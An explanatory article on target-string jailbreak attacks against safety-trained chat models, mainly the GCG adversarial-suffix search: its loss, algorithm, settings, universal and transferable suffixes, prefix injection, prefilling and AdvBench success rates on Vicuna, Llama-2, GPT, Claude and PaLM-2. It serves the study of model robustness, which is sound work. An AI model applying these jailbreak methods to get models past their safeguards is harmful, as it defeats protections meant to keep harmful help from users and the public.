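# Target-string attacks on language models: GCG and the weaker refusal that follows a model's own words

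## How a chat model comes to refuse or to answer

A target-string attack on a language model is a search for an input that makes the model produce text the attacker chose beforehand, called the target string. Most of these attacks aim at chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, and the target is usually only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is". The model writes the rest. If it gives help that it would otherwise have refused, the attack has worked as a jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which automatically searches for text to add after the user's request, called an adversarial suffix.

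A target-string attack can succeed for more than one reason. The model may refuse less often once its own answer has begun with words of agreement, in which case any method of producing those words would work equally well. The suffix may also affect the model in another way. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing how a chat model produces text and what its training changes.

### Tokens and turns

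A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, their plain-language account of GCG, that models such as Meta's Llama had about 32,000 tokens at the time of the first GCG experiments. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes several hundred repetitions of this step, and each time the input includes every token the model has already written.

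The probability of a whole string is therefore a product. For a string of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ after a prompt x:

P(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Suppose a model about to refuse gives "Sure" a probability of 0.002 as its first token. After "Sure", a comma might have a probability of 0.9, then "here" 0.8 and "is" 0.7. The whole opening, "Sure, here is", then has a probability of about 0.001. These numbers are invented, but they show how one unlikely token can account for nearly all of a string's improbability.

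*Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, explains that language models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they are tuned for chat. A chat template turns the conversation into one sequence, with markers between its parts. The system turn holds standing instructions, the user turn holds the user's message, and the assistant turn holds the model's own words. In many templates, the sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

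Developers choose their own markers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different ones for Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, and the Gemma-2 template has no system turn. The formatting also affects safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares models trained to imitate another model's outputs with the base models they came from. It repeats the comparison while removing parts of the template step by step. The formatting substantially changed how much safety the imitating models lost, though no single part of the template explained the loss.

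### Safety training

A base model is trained on a very large body of text to continue documents. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mixture of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more probable. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts probability towards the preferred one.

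All of these methods adjust next-token probabilities, without adding a separate step that inspects the request and blocks the answer. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model gives high probability to the tokens that begin a refusal. The model then generates the rest of the refusal token by token, like any other text.

The developers of the open model family OLMo 3 released its intermediate versions, so refusal can be compared across training stages. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. That fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning for ordinary chat, and was 3.9% after the last stage of reinforcement learning. The small difference between the last two figures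 deserves little weight, because an automated judge labelled one answer per request. The examples that teach refusal can be a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe, in which a safety dataset called CoCoNot supplied 10,957 of the 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The resulting refusals usually begin with the same few words. Qi and colleagues tested 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that a version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Consistent with this, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that, on harmful questions, the tokens whose probabilities differed most between a safety-trained model and its base model included "I", "'m" and "cannot".

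### What an attacker can reach

Attacks also differ in the access they need. In its treatment of predictive AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries. In work on chat models, the distinction usually depends on access to the weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker who has them can compute the exact probability of a refusal and of an answer that opens with "Sure", as Zou and colleagues explain, and can calculate how a change to the prompt would shift each. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can find an attack on a model whose weights are available and then try it on another. If the attack also works on the second model, it is said to transfer.

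People who run a model on their own machines can write in the assistant turn, but users of an ordinary chat window cannot. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a black-box attacker as one who can neither change the system prompt nor alter the message history, so that attacker cannot write in the assistant turn either.

### Exact sentences and affirmative prefixes

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to discuss pancakes. An attacker might want the model to write one exact sentence, such as "Pancakes need two eggs." The attack succeeds if those words appear and fails otherwise, so nobody has to judge whether the model has helped. Zou and colleagues built such a test from 500 harmful strings averaging 16 tokens. Longer strings are harder to produce. If each of 16 tokens had a hypothetical probability of 0.9, a random draw would produce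 the full string only about 19% of the time.

The other kind of target is an affirmative prefix, such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", which leaves the recipe open. Zou and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring a prefix to a complete answer when the aim is to get a request answered. A model could answer in many acceptable ways, some of which may be far more probable than the text an attacker writes down. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a universal suffix, one that works for many requests. They did not shorten the target to "Sure", because a suffix could produce that word by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the prefix ties the agreement to that request.

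Users had tried a simpler version by hand, asking the model to start its answer with "Sure" or a similar word. Wei and colleagues studied a more elaborate form, which they called prefix injection, and proposed that it works in two steps. First, the model follows the instruction to begin with certain words because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Then, because refusals rarely follow an enthusiastic opening in the model's pretraining text, the model tends to continue with the answer.

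Their test used 32 harmful prompts and hand-labelled answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 3% of the prompts when they were sent unaltered and with 22% under prefix injection. When the neutral "Hello!" replaced the enthusiastic opening, it complied with 6%. This supports the claim that the opening's wording matters, though the difference is only seven prompts against two. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 complied with none under either opening. Zou and colleagues tested 388 harmful requests with a plain instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here's". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the evaluators counted as successful, rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. It stayed at zero on two Claude models and on Google's PaLM-2.

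Neither test shows at what point an attack failed. The model may have ignored the instruction and apologised at once, or it may have written "Sure" and then declined.

### The two factors

A simple decomposition separates these points. Let the context be everything in the sequence before the answer begins. Then:

P(prefix, then compliance | context) = P(prefix | context) × P(compliance | context, prefix)

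This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen, and it holds for any model and any prompt. The first factor is the chance that the answer opens with the prefix. The second is the chance that the answer complies with the request, given that it opens that way.

The numbers in this example are again invented. Without an attack, the pancake model opens with "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" once in a thousand tries, and it gives a real recipe in half of those cases. The chance of both is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in two thousand. If an attack raises the chance of the opening to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the chance of both rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model was just as likely to give a recipe after that opening before the attack, but ordinary testing would hardly ever have shown this because the opening was so rare. If the developer then retrains the model so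 that it complies only once in a hundred times after the opening, the same attack gets a recipe with probability 0.9 × 0.01, or less than 1%, even though it still produces the opening nine times in ten.

In shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This would put a model in the first of these positions, with a tiny first factor and a large second one.

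Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *AdvPrefix*. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete answers that begin with it, and only some of those answers comply with the request. A search that makes the prefix more likely may therefore make the non-compliant answers more likely, so they choose target prefixes by how easily the model produces them and how often it complies once the prefix is in place.

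The product leaves out compliant answers that begin differently, so a model's overall rate of compliance can be higher than the product for any one prefix. Zhu and colleagues observed, for instance, that Llama-3 tends to start with "Here" rather than the standard target's "Sure". When the goal is only to produce an exact sentence, the second factor drops out because producing the string is already success. Such an experiment measures how well an attack can steer the model's output, not whether the model would go on to help.

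### Generated and inserted text

An attacker who can write in the assistant turn does not need to search for a prompt. The attacker can prefill the turn, which means inserting its first words so that the model continues from text it did not write. Prefilling also has everyday uses, such as Hugging Face's example of inserting the first characters of a data record so that the model completes it in the right format. An attacker who prefills an affirmative prefix sets the first factor to 1 directly.

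The model computes next-token probabilities from its weights and the tokens in the sequence, and the sequence doesn't record who put each token there. In an identical context, the probabilities are therefore the same whether the model generated the prefix or someone inserted it. Prefilling lets an experiment measure the second factor directly, without waiting for an opening that the model might produce once in a thousand tries.

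Two contexts are identical only if their role markers match as well as their words, so the same sentence is a different input in the user turn than in the assistant turn. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keeps a false sum (5 × 16 = 96) identical to the byte across five conditions and changes only the role marker around it.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they write out a trace of intermediate steps, which becomes part of the context for the answer. Latif and colleagues switched this trace on and off in four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights. With the trace on, unsafe final answers became more common at every size, rising from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The increase was statistically significant in all but the largest. According to Hugging Face, prefilling a reasoning model's answer closes the reasoning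 section before the model generates anything. The inserted "Sure" therefore follows no new reasoning, whereas a "Sure" the model wrote itself would normally follow a full trace.

GCG also changes the context, because the suffix stays in the user turn while the model writes the rest of its response, even if the search chose the suffix only for its effect on the opening. The second factor under GCG is therefore the probability of compliance given the request, the suffix and the prefix, while under plain prefilling it is the probability given only the request and the prefix. The two probabilities may be equal, but the decomposition does not require them to be.

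An attack can change the chance that the model opens with the affirmative prefix, the chance that it complies after that opening, or both. Comparing a GCG suffix with prefilling can sometimes show that the suffix changes the second. Suppose that prefilling the pancake model with the prefix produces a recipe in 50% of attempts, and that under the suffix 80% of all answers open with the same prefix and go on to give a recipe. That 80% is the product of the two chances, and the first cannot exceed 100%, so the chance of compliance after the opening must be at least 80% under the suffix. The suffix has therefore done more than supply the opening. A result of 45% would be ambiguous, because the suffix could produce the opening 90% of the time and leave the chance of compliance after it at 50%, or produce the opening 50% of the time and raise that chance to 90%.

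## How GCG searches for a suffix

GCG searches for a suffix in the user turn that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen affirmative prefix. It changes only the suffix, but the number of possible suffixes is enormous. For images, attackers already had an efficient search that changes the input gradually. Most of GCG's design follows from the fact that text can't be changed this way.

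### Why text is harder to search than images

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers. An attacker who has the network's weights defines a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This procedure, called gradient descent, works because each step can be very small.

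Tokens come from a fixed list, so a token cannot be changed by a small amount. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token, so an attacker who can only type text cannot enter it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason standard image attacks do not carry over directly to text.

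Trying every suffix isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different 20-token suffixes.

### Searches before GCG

Researchers had been working on this problem for several years, mostly with text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that is present and 0 for all the others. Swapping character a for character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector, then:

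estimated change in loss = g(b) − g(a)

One forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single-character swap in the text. Finding the exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each swap, or 6,900 passes for a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70.

The estimate assumes the loss is linear, which is accurate only for small changes, and a swap is not small. HotFlip still worked well on the classifiers it attacked. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined it with a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each stage. They changed at most 10% of the characters and fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles, counting only wrong answers given with 90% confidence.

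Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate, averaged over a batch of examples, to find short strings that would work on any input. One of the models they attacked judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

GCG's closest relative, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), was designed for a different purpose, to find prompts that reveal what a model learned in pretraining, such as how to tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one. AutoPrompt works on one position in the prompt at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary token there and shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates. It then runs the model once with each shortlisted token to find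 its exact effect, and puts the best one in the prompt.

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) also shortlists tokens and then checks them exactly. Jones, Dragan and colleagues designed it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) to search for a prompt and an output together, for example a French prompt that a model continues in English. AutoPrompt takes the gradient at the current token, while ARCA averages gradients taken at several randomly chosen tokens. Jones and colleagues found that averaging worked better, and conjectured that this is partly because gradient-based estimates get worse with distance from the point where the gradient was taken.

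GBDA and PEZ handle the discreteness of text differently, by searching in a continuous space and converting the result to tokens. In GBDA, the method of Guo and colleagues, each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single token, and the model receives a mixture of embeddings weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities smoothly, using a random sampling formula called Gumbel-softmax that keeps the mixtures close to single tokens. The attacker then draws actual tokens from the probabilities. Guo and colleagues noted that some draws may fail even when the search has minimised its loss, because the loss is computed on mixtures rather than on the tokens the attack has to use.

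*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps a freely adjustable vector for each position. At every step, PEZ finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the adjustable vectors. Small updates add up until a different token becomes the nearest. If the search instead converted the vectors themselves to tokens after every step, it could get stuck, because a small update would often lead back to the same token.

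By the middle of 2023, none of this had produced a dependable attack on a safety-trained chat model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested ARCA and GBDA on three models. The targets were one to three tokens of toxic text, and the attacker controlled up to 30 tokens. With those tokens after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, and in 8% on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic text. GBDA succeeded in 16% and 1%, respectively. Chat models were harder to attack partly because the chat template puts a marker between the attacker's text and the answer, so the attacker no longer controls the tokens immediately before the output.

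Low success rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on problems they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a rare token, one that appeared for about one input in a million. They then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

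They also attacked models that accept images as well as text, and gradient descent on the pixels produced the chosen toxic output every time. The text part of these models was similar to the chat models that had resisted, so they conjectured that a better text search would also succeed. The brute-force test supports the claim that the searches were weak, but it used a model much easier to attack than Vicuna and could not show that a successful text input existed for Vicuna.

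### The loss

Carlini and Nasr were also among the authors of the GCG paper, which followed later that year. Zou and colleagues define GCG's loss as the negative logarithm of the target string's probability. Let x be everything the model reads before its answer, including the template, the request and the suffix, and let t₁ to t_H be the tokens of the target:

L(x) = −log P(t₁ t₂ … t_H | x)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term for each target token:

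L(x) = −log P(t₁ | x) − log P(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log P(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

Each term is zero when the model gives that token a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. The attacker computes all the terms in one forward pass by putting the whole target into the assistant turn, as though the model had already written it, and reading off the probability of each target token at its position.

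The invented probabilities for "Sure, here is" in the earlier example were 0.002, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their negative natural logarithms are 6.21, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, which add up to a loss of 6.90. About 90% of that loss comes from "Sure". A suffix that raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.95 and changed nothing else would cut the total to 0.74. Most of the remaining loss would then come from the later tokens, so raising their probabilities would reduce it more.

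Jones and colleagues point out that a model that always picks its most probable token is sure to output any string with a probability of at least 0.5. This corresponds to a GCG loss below about 0.69. The target can also appear at a higher loss, as it would in the example at 0.74, because each of its four tokens has a probability above 0.5 given the tokens before it.

In the two-factor decomposition, GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of the first factor, the probability that the answer opens with the prefix. The loss doesn't depend on what the model writes after the prefix, so two suffixes that make the prefix equally likely get the same loss, even if one leads to a full answer and the other to a refusal in the next sentence.

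Zou and colleagues still expected compliance to follow. Their intuition was that a model most likely to begin with the affirmative opening would probably go on to answer. Carlini and colleagues had used the same kind of target and reported that once a model began with harmful text, it continued that way without further help from the attacker. But their own outputs include exceptions. In one, Vicuna produced the insult they were after, then called it a joke and politely offered assistance. Their automatic check counted this as a success because it looked only for the target words.

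### Why the target is an affirmative prefix

The loss gives a reason, beyond those Zou and colleagues stated, to target a prefix rather than a complete answer. Suppose the target is a 300-token pancake recipe written by the attacker, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 after the ones before it. Those tokens contribute about 208 to the loss, while the word "Sure" contributes 6.21. A suffix that raised the probability of each recipe token from 0.5 to 0.515 would lower the loss by about 8.9, more than a suffix that made "Sure" certain. The search would then favor matching the attacker's wording over overcoming the refusal. A prefix of a few tokens keeps the loss concentrated where the model either refuses or begins to answer.

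Carlini and colleagues targeted the opening of the answer to reduce computation. They wanted toxic answers of any wording, which a classifier could have recognised. To optimise the classifier's output directly, they would have had to generate each answer token by token and compute gradients through every step. Fixing the first few tokens as the target reduced this to one forward pass.

A target can also be too short. Zou and colleagues noted that specifying only the first token was often enough in attacks on image-and-text models. For text, they repeated the request in the target. Because the loss has a term for each target token, this guards against suffixes that change the subject. If a suffix gets the model in the pancake example to tell a joke instead, "Sure" becomes likely, and so perhaps do ", here is a". But the next target token is "pancake", and a model about to tell a joke gives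 it a very low probability. That one term keeps the total loss high, so the search tends to select suffixes that keep the model on the subject of pancakes.

### One step of the search

GCG stands for "greedy coordinate gradient". The method is greedy because at each step it takes the best swap it has found, without planning ahead. It is a coordinate method because it changes one position in the suffix at a time, and it uses the gradient to shortlist candidate swaps.

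The search needs some text to start from. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software collection of text-search methods, start their version of GCG with 20 exclamation marks. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. Every position gets one number for each token in the vocabulary.
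2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers. These are the tokens that the gradient estimates would lower the loss most.
3. Build a batch of B candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one swap, made by choosing a position at random and then a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate to compute its exact loss.
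5. Replace the current suffix with the candidate that has the lowest loss, and start again.

The first step computes the same quantity as HotFlip, but for tokens. The model turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up a row in a table, so the entry for token v is the dot product of v's embedding with the gradient at the current embedding. The estimated change from replacing token a with token b is again g(b) − g(a). Since g(a) is the same for every candidate at a given position, sorting tokens by g(b) also sorts them by the estimated change.

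The attacker needs the model's weights to compute this gradient, so GCG is a white-box method. Using the finished suffix only requires sending text.

Each iteration of the published algorithm ends by comparing the candidates with one another, but not with the suffix they came from. If all the candidates are worse than that suffix, the search still accepts the best of them, and the loss rises. For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues therefore ran 500 steps and used the suffix with the lowest loss rather than the last one.

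GCG and AutoPrompt differ mainly in the third step. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests candidates only there. GCG draws candidates from all positions, then uses their exact losses to choose which position to change. An AutoPrompt step may gain little if the chosen position already holds a good token, while GCG can change a different position. Zou and colleagues found that this "seemingly minor" difference raised the success rate for exact harmful strings on Vicuna from 25% to 88%.

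The settings of that comparison may have widened the gap. Both methods used a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512 candidates. AutoPrompt considers only one position in each step, so it had only 256 different swaps to draw from. If it drew its batch in the same way as GCG, at least half of its evaluations in each step were repeats. Zou and colleagues matched the number of evaluations, but not necessarily the number of distinct candidates.

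### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows why the exact evaluation matters. The vocabulary has three words, "lamp", "river" and "seven", and the suffix has two positions. The request is for a pancake recipe, and the target is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". The current suffix is "lamp lamp", with a loss of 5.0.

At the first position, the gradient entries are 0.4 for "lamp", −1.6 for "river" and −0.2 for "seven". Replacing "lamp" with "river" should therefore change the loss by −1.6 − 0.4 = −2.0, to an estimated 3.0. At the second position, the entries are 0.1 for "lamp", −0.3 for "river" and −1.1 for "seven". With a shortlist of two words per position, all four possible swaps qualify, and a random batch of three happens to leave one out:

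| Suffix after the swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| river lamp | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| seven lamp | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| lamp river | 4.6 | not evaluated |
| lamp seven | 3.8 | 3.6 |

"River lamp" has the best gradient estimate, but its exact loss is 4.7, barely better than the starting point. The estimate for "lamp seven" was less promising but much more accurate. GCG keeps "lamp seven", which raises the target's probability from 0.7% to 2.7%. A method that followed the gradient without checking exact losses would have taken "river lamp" and reached 0.9%. A search that could change only the first position, as AutoPrompt's would be if it had chosen that one, would have ended the step with "seven lamp" and a probability of 1.1%.

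The next step computes a new gradient with "lamp seven" in place. The old entries no longer apply, because the effect of a word at one position can depend on the word at the other. "River" might now be a better or worse choice for the first position than before.

With nine possible suffixes, of course, anyone could simply try them all.

### The published settings

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps, counting the 20 that leave the suffix unchanged. Evaluating all of them exactly at every step would take 320 million forward passes over the run.

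The shortlists reduce the 640,000 possible swaps to 20 × 256 = 5,120 (0.8%), and GCG evaluates a batch of about a tenth of these in each step. The batch covers fewer than one in a thousand of all possible swaps, and even the best swap on the shortlists has only about a 10% chance of being in it. GCG compensates by repeating the step, and in 500 steps it can change each of the 20 positions 25 times on average.

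A full run needs 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward evaluations and 500 gradient computations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the budget as 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. The two counts match if each gradient computation counts as one evaluation, since 2 × 500 × 513 = 513,000.

Exact evaluation therefore accounts for nearly all of the computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif put one run of the original GCG at roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on the models they tested, which had between 8 and 26 billion parameters. That averages about 1.2 trillion operations for each of the 256,000 evaluations. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, which can need only one to five gradient computations.

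The gradient improves the search, but by less than GCG's name might suggest. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods under the same computing limit. A later variant of GCG had an average rank of about 3, which worsened to about 5 when they replaced its gradient with random numbers. The original GCG averaged about 4.5, so shortlisting candidates at random and then evaluating them exactly lowered the loss nearly as well as GCG itself.

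### One suffix for many requests

The procedure so far produces a suffix for one request. It can lower the loss in ways that don't help with other requests. For the pancake request, a suffix containing the word "recipe" might make the target more likely simply because the target also contains that word.

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues used several requests at once, each with its own target. The target for a pancake request might be "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and for a request to write a birthday poem it would be "Sure, here is a birthday poem". The suffix s is the same for all of them, and the search minimises the sum of their losses:

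L₁(request₁ + s) + L₂(request₂ + s) + … + L_m(request_m + s)

The targets share only their opening words, so a suffix that hints at pancakes does little to make the model produce the target about the poem. The search therefore has to favour suffixes that make the model agree to whatever request it was given and repeat that request.

The steps are the same as before, with two additions. First, the search clips each request's gradient to unit length and adds the gradients up, because it needs one shortlist per position for all the requests together. Without clipping, a request with a very large gradient could determine the shortlists almost alone. Clipping does not affect the final choice, because the search picks the winner by the sum of the exact, unclipped losses.

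The other addition is a schedule that starts the search with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start. It also saves computation, because each candidate needs one forward pass for every request in use. With all 25 requests used in their experiments and 512 candidates, a step takes 12,800 forward passes on each model. A 500-step run with all 25 requests included throughout would take 6.4 million.

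The schedule for adding requests is the only part of the search that checks whether the attack has succeeded as well as how likely the target is. If success there requires the model to comply, what the model does after the prefix affects when a new request is added. It doesn't affect the choice between swaps, which depends only on the losses.

To find suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues extended the sum to several models. For two of their suffixes they combined losses from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and for a third they added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Gradients from different models are easy to add when the models share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because each entry then refers to the same token in every model. Gradients for embeddings lack this advantage because two models can share a vocabulary and still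 represent its tokens with entirely different vectors.

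## What GCG achieved in its 2023 tests, and how the results have held up

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make a model reproduce word for word, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are requests written as instructions. Both cover themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then generated the rest by showing an "uncensored" version of Vicuna five examples at a time and having it write ten more. Some of the strings are explicit threats, while one is only a remark that the President is above the law.

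Other researchers soon adopted AdvBench. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing models by attacking them) and found that these papers reused AdvBench more than any other dataset. The version they used has 520 behaviours.

### Exact strings and attempts to comply

The strings test involves no request, and the search controls the entire user prompt. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, so an exact match requires every token of the string to be the most probable one given the prompt and the tokens before it.

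Under greedy decoding, a lower GCG loss does not always bring the model closer to writing the target string exactly. For example, the target "Pancakes need two eggs." has five tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. One prompt might make every token certain except "two", which has a probability of 0.4, while "three" has 0.5. The whole string then has a probability of 0.4, but the model never writes it. Under another prompt, each of the five tokens might be the top choice with a probability of 0.6. The string's probability is then only 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, but the model writes it every time. GCG's loss is still lower for the first prompt (0.92 against 2.55).

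In the behaviours test, the search changes only the suffix after the request. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, even if it lacked the knowledge to do so correctly. They noted that deciding this may take human judgment.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

In the first experiments, the team attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, with access to their weights. They ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 behaviours. To find a universal suffix, they ran one search on 25 behaviours, then tested the suffix on 100 others. The table gives the success rates of GCG and the three older methods.

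| Model | Method | Exact string | Suffix for one request | Universal suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

PEZ and GBDA never produced an exact string, although each ran 16 searches at once and kept the best. AutoPrompt came closer, with a final loss of 0.5 on the Vicuna strings, against 0.1 for GCG. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, they imply typical token probabilities of about 61% and 90%. That difference matters a great deal when about 16 tokens in a row must all be the model's top choice.

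The choice of search method matters much less when the model only has to open with agreement and then help. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on single requests and equally well with a universal suffix. Any reasonably good search could apparently overcome Vicuna's refusals, so GCG's near-perfect scores there are weak evidence of its strength. Llama-2 was harder to attack, and GCG's universal suffix worked on more than twice as many new requests there as AutoPrompt's.

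The universal suffix for Llama-2 also worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, while suffixes made for individual requests worked on only 56% of theirs. This is surprising, because one would expect a tailored suffix to do at least as well. The universal search may do better because it cannot rely on tokens that suit only one request's target, and because it checks that the suffix works before adding each new request. But the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

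The text of the GCG paper differs slightly from its tables. It gives 55% instead of 57% for exact strings on Llama-2. It also gives 88% as the success rate for behaviours on that model, but 88% is the universal suffix's rate on the 25 requests used to find it.

### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They used 388 requests and four suffixes: the two Vicuna suffixes, the one optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together, and a long suffix that joined those three.

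| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
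| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble row has the highest figures because a request counted as answered if any of the four suffixes worked. PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail than the others, because the team sampled eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. This allowed up to 32 answers per request in the ensemble. For GPT and Claude, the team used settings meant to give the same answer every time.

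Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification. Here too the text and the tables disagree. The text gives ensemble rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so whether the attack worked on more than half of the GPT-4 requests depends on which figure one uses.

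Newer models seemed more robust, and Claude 2 complied with only about 8 of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks often transfer well between a model and its copies. The researchers proposed building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether attacks would then transfer better to those models. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before the model received them.

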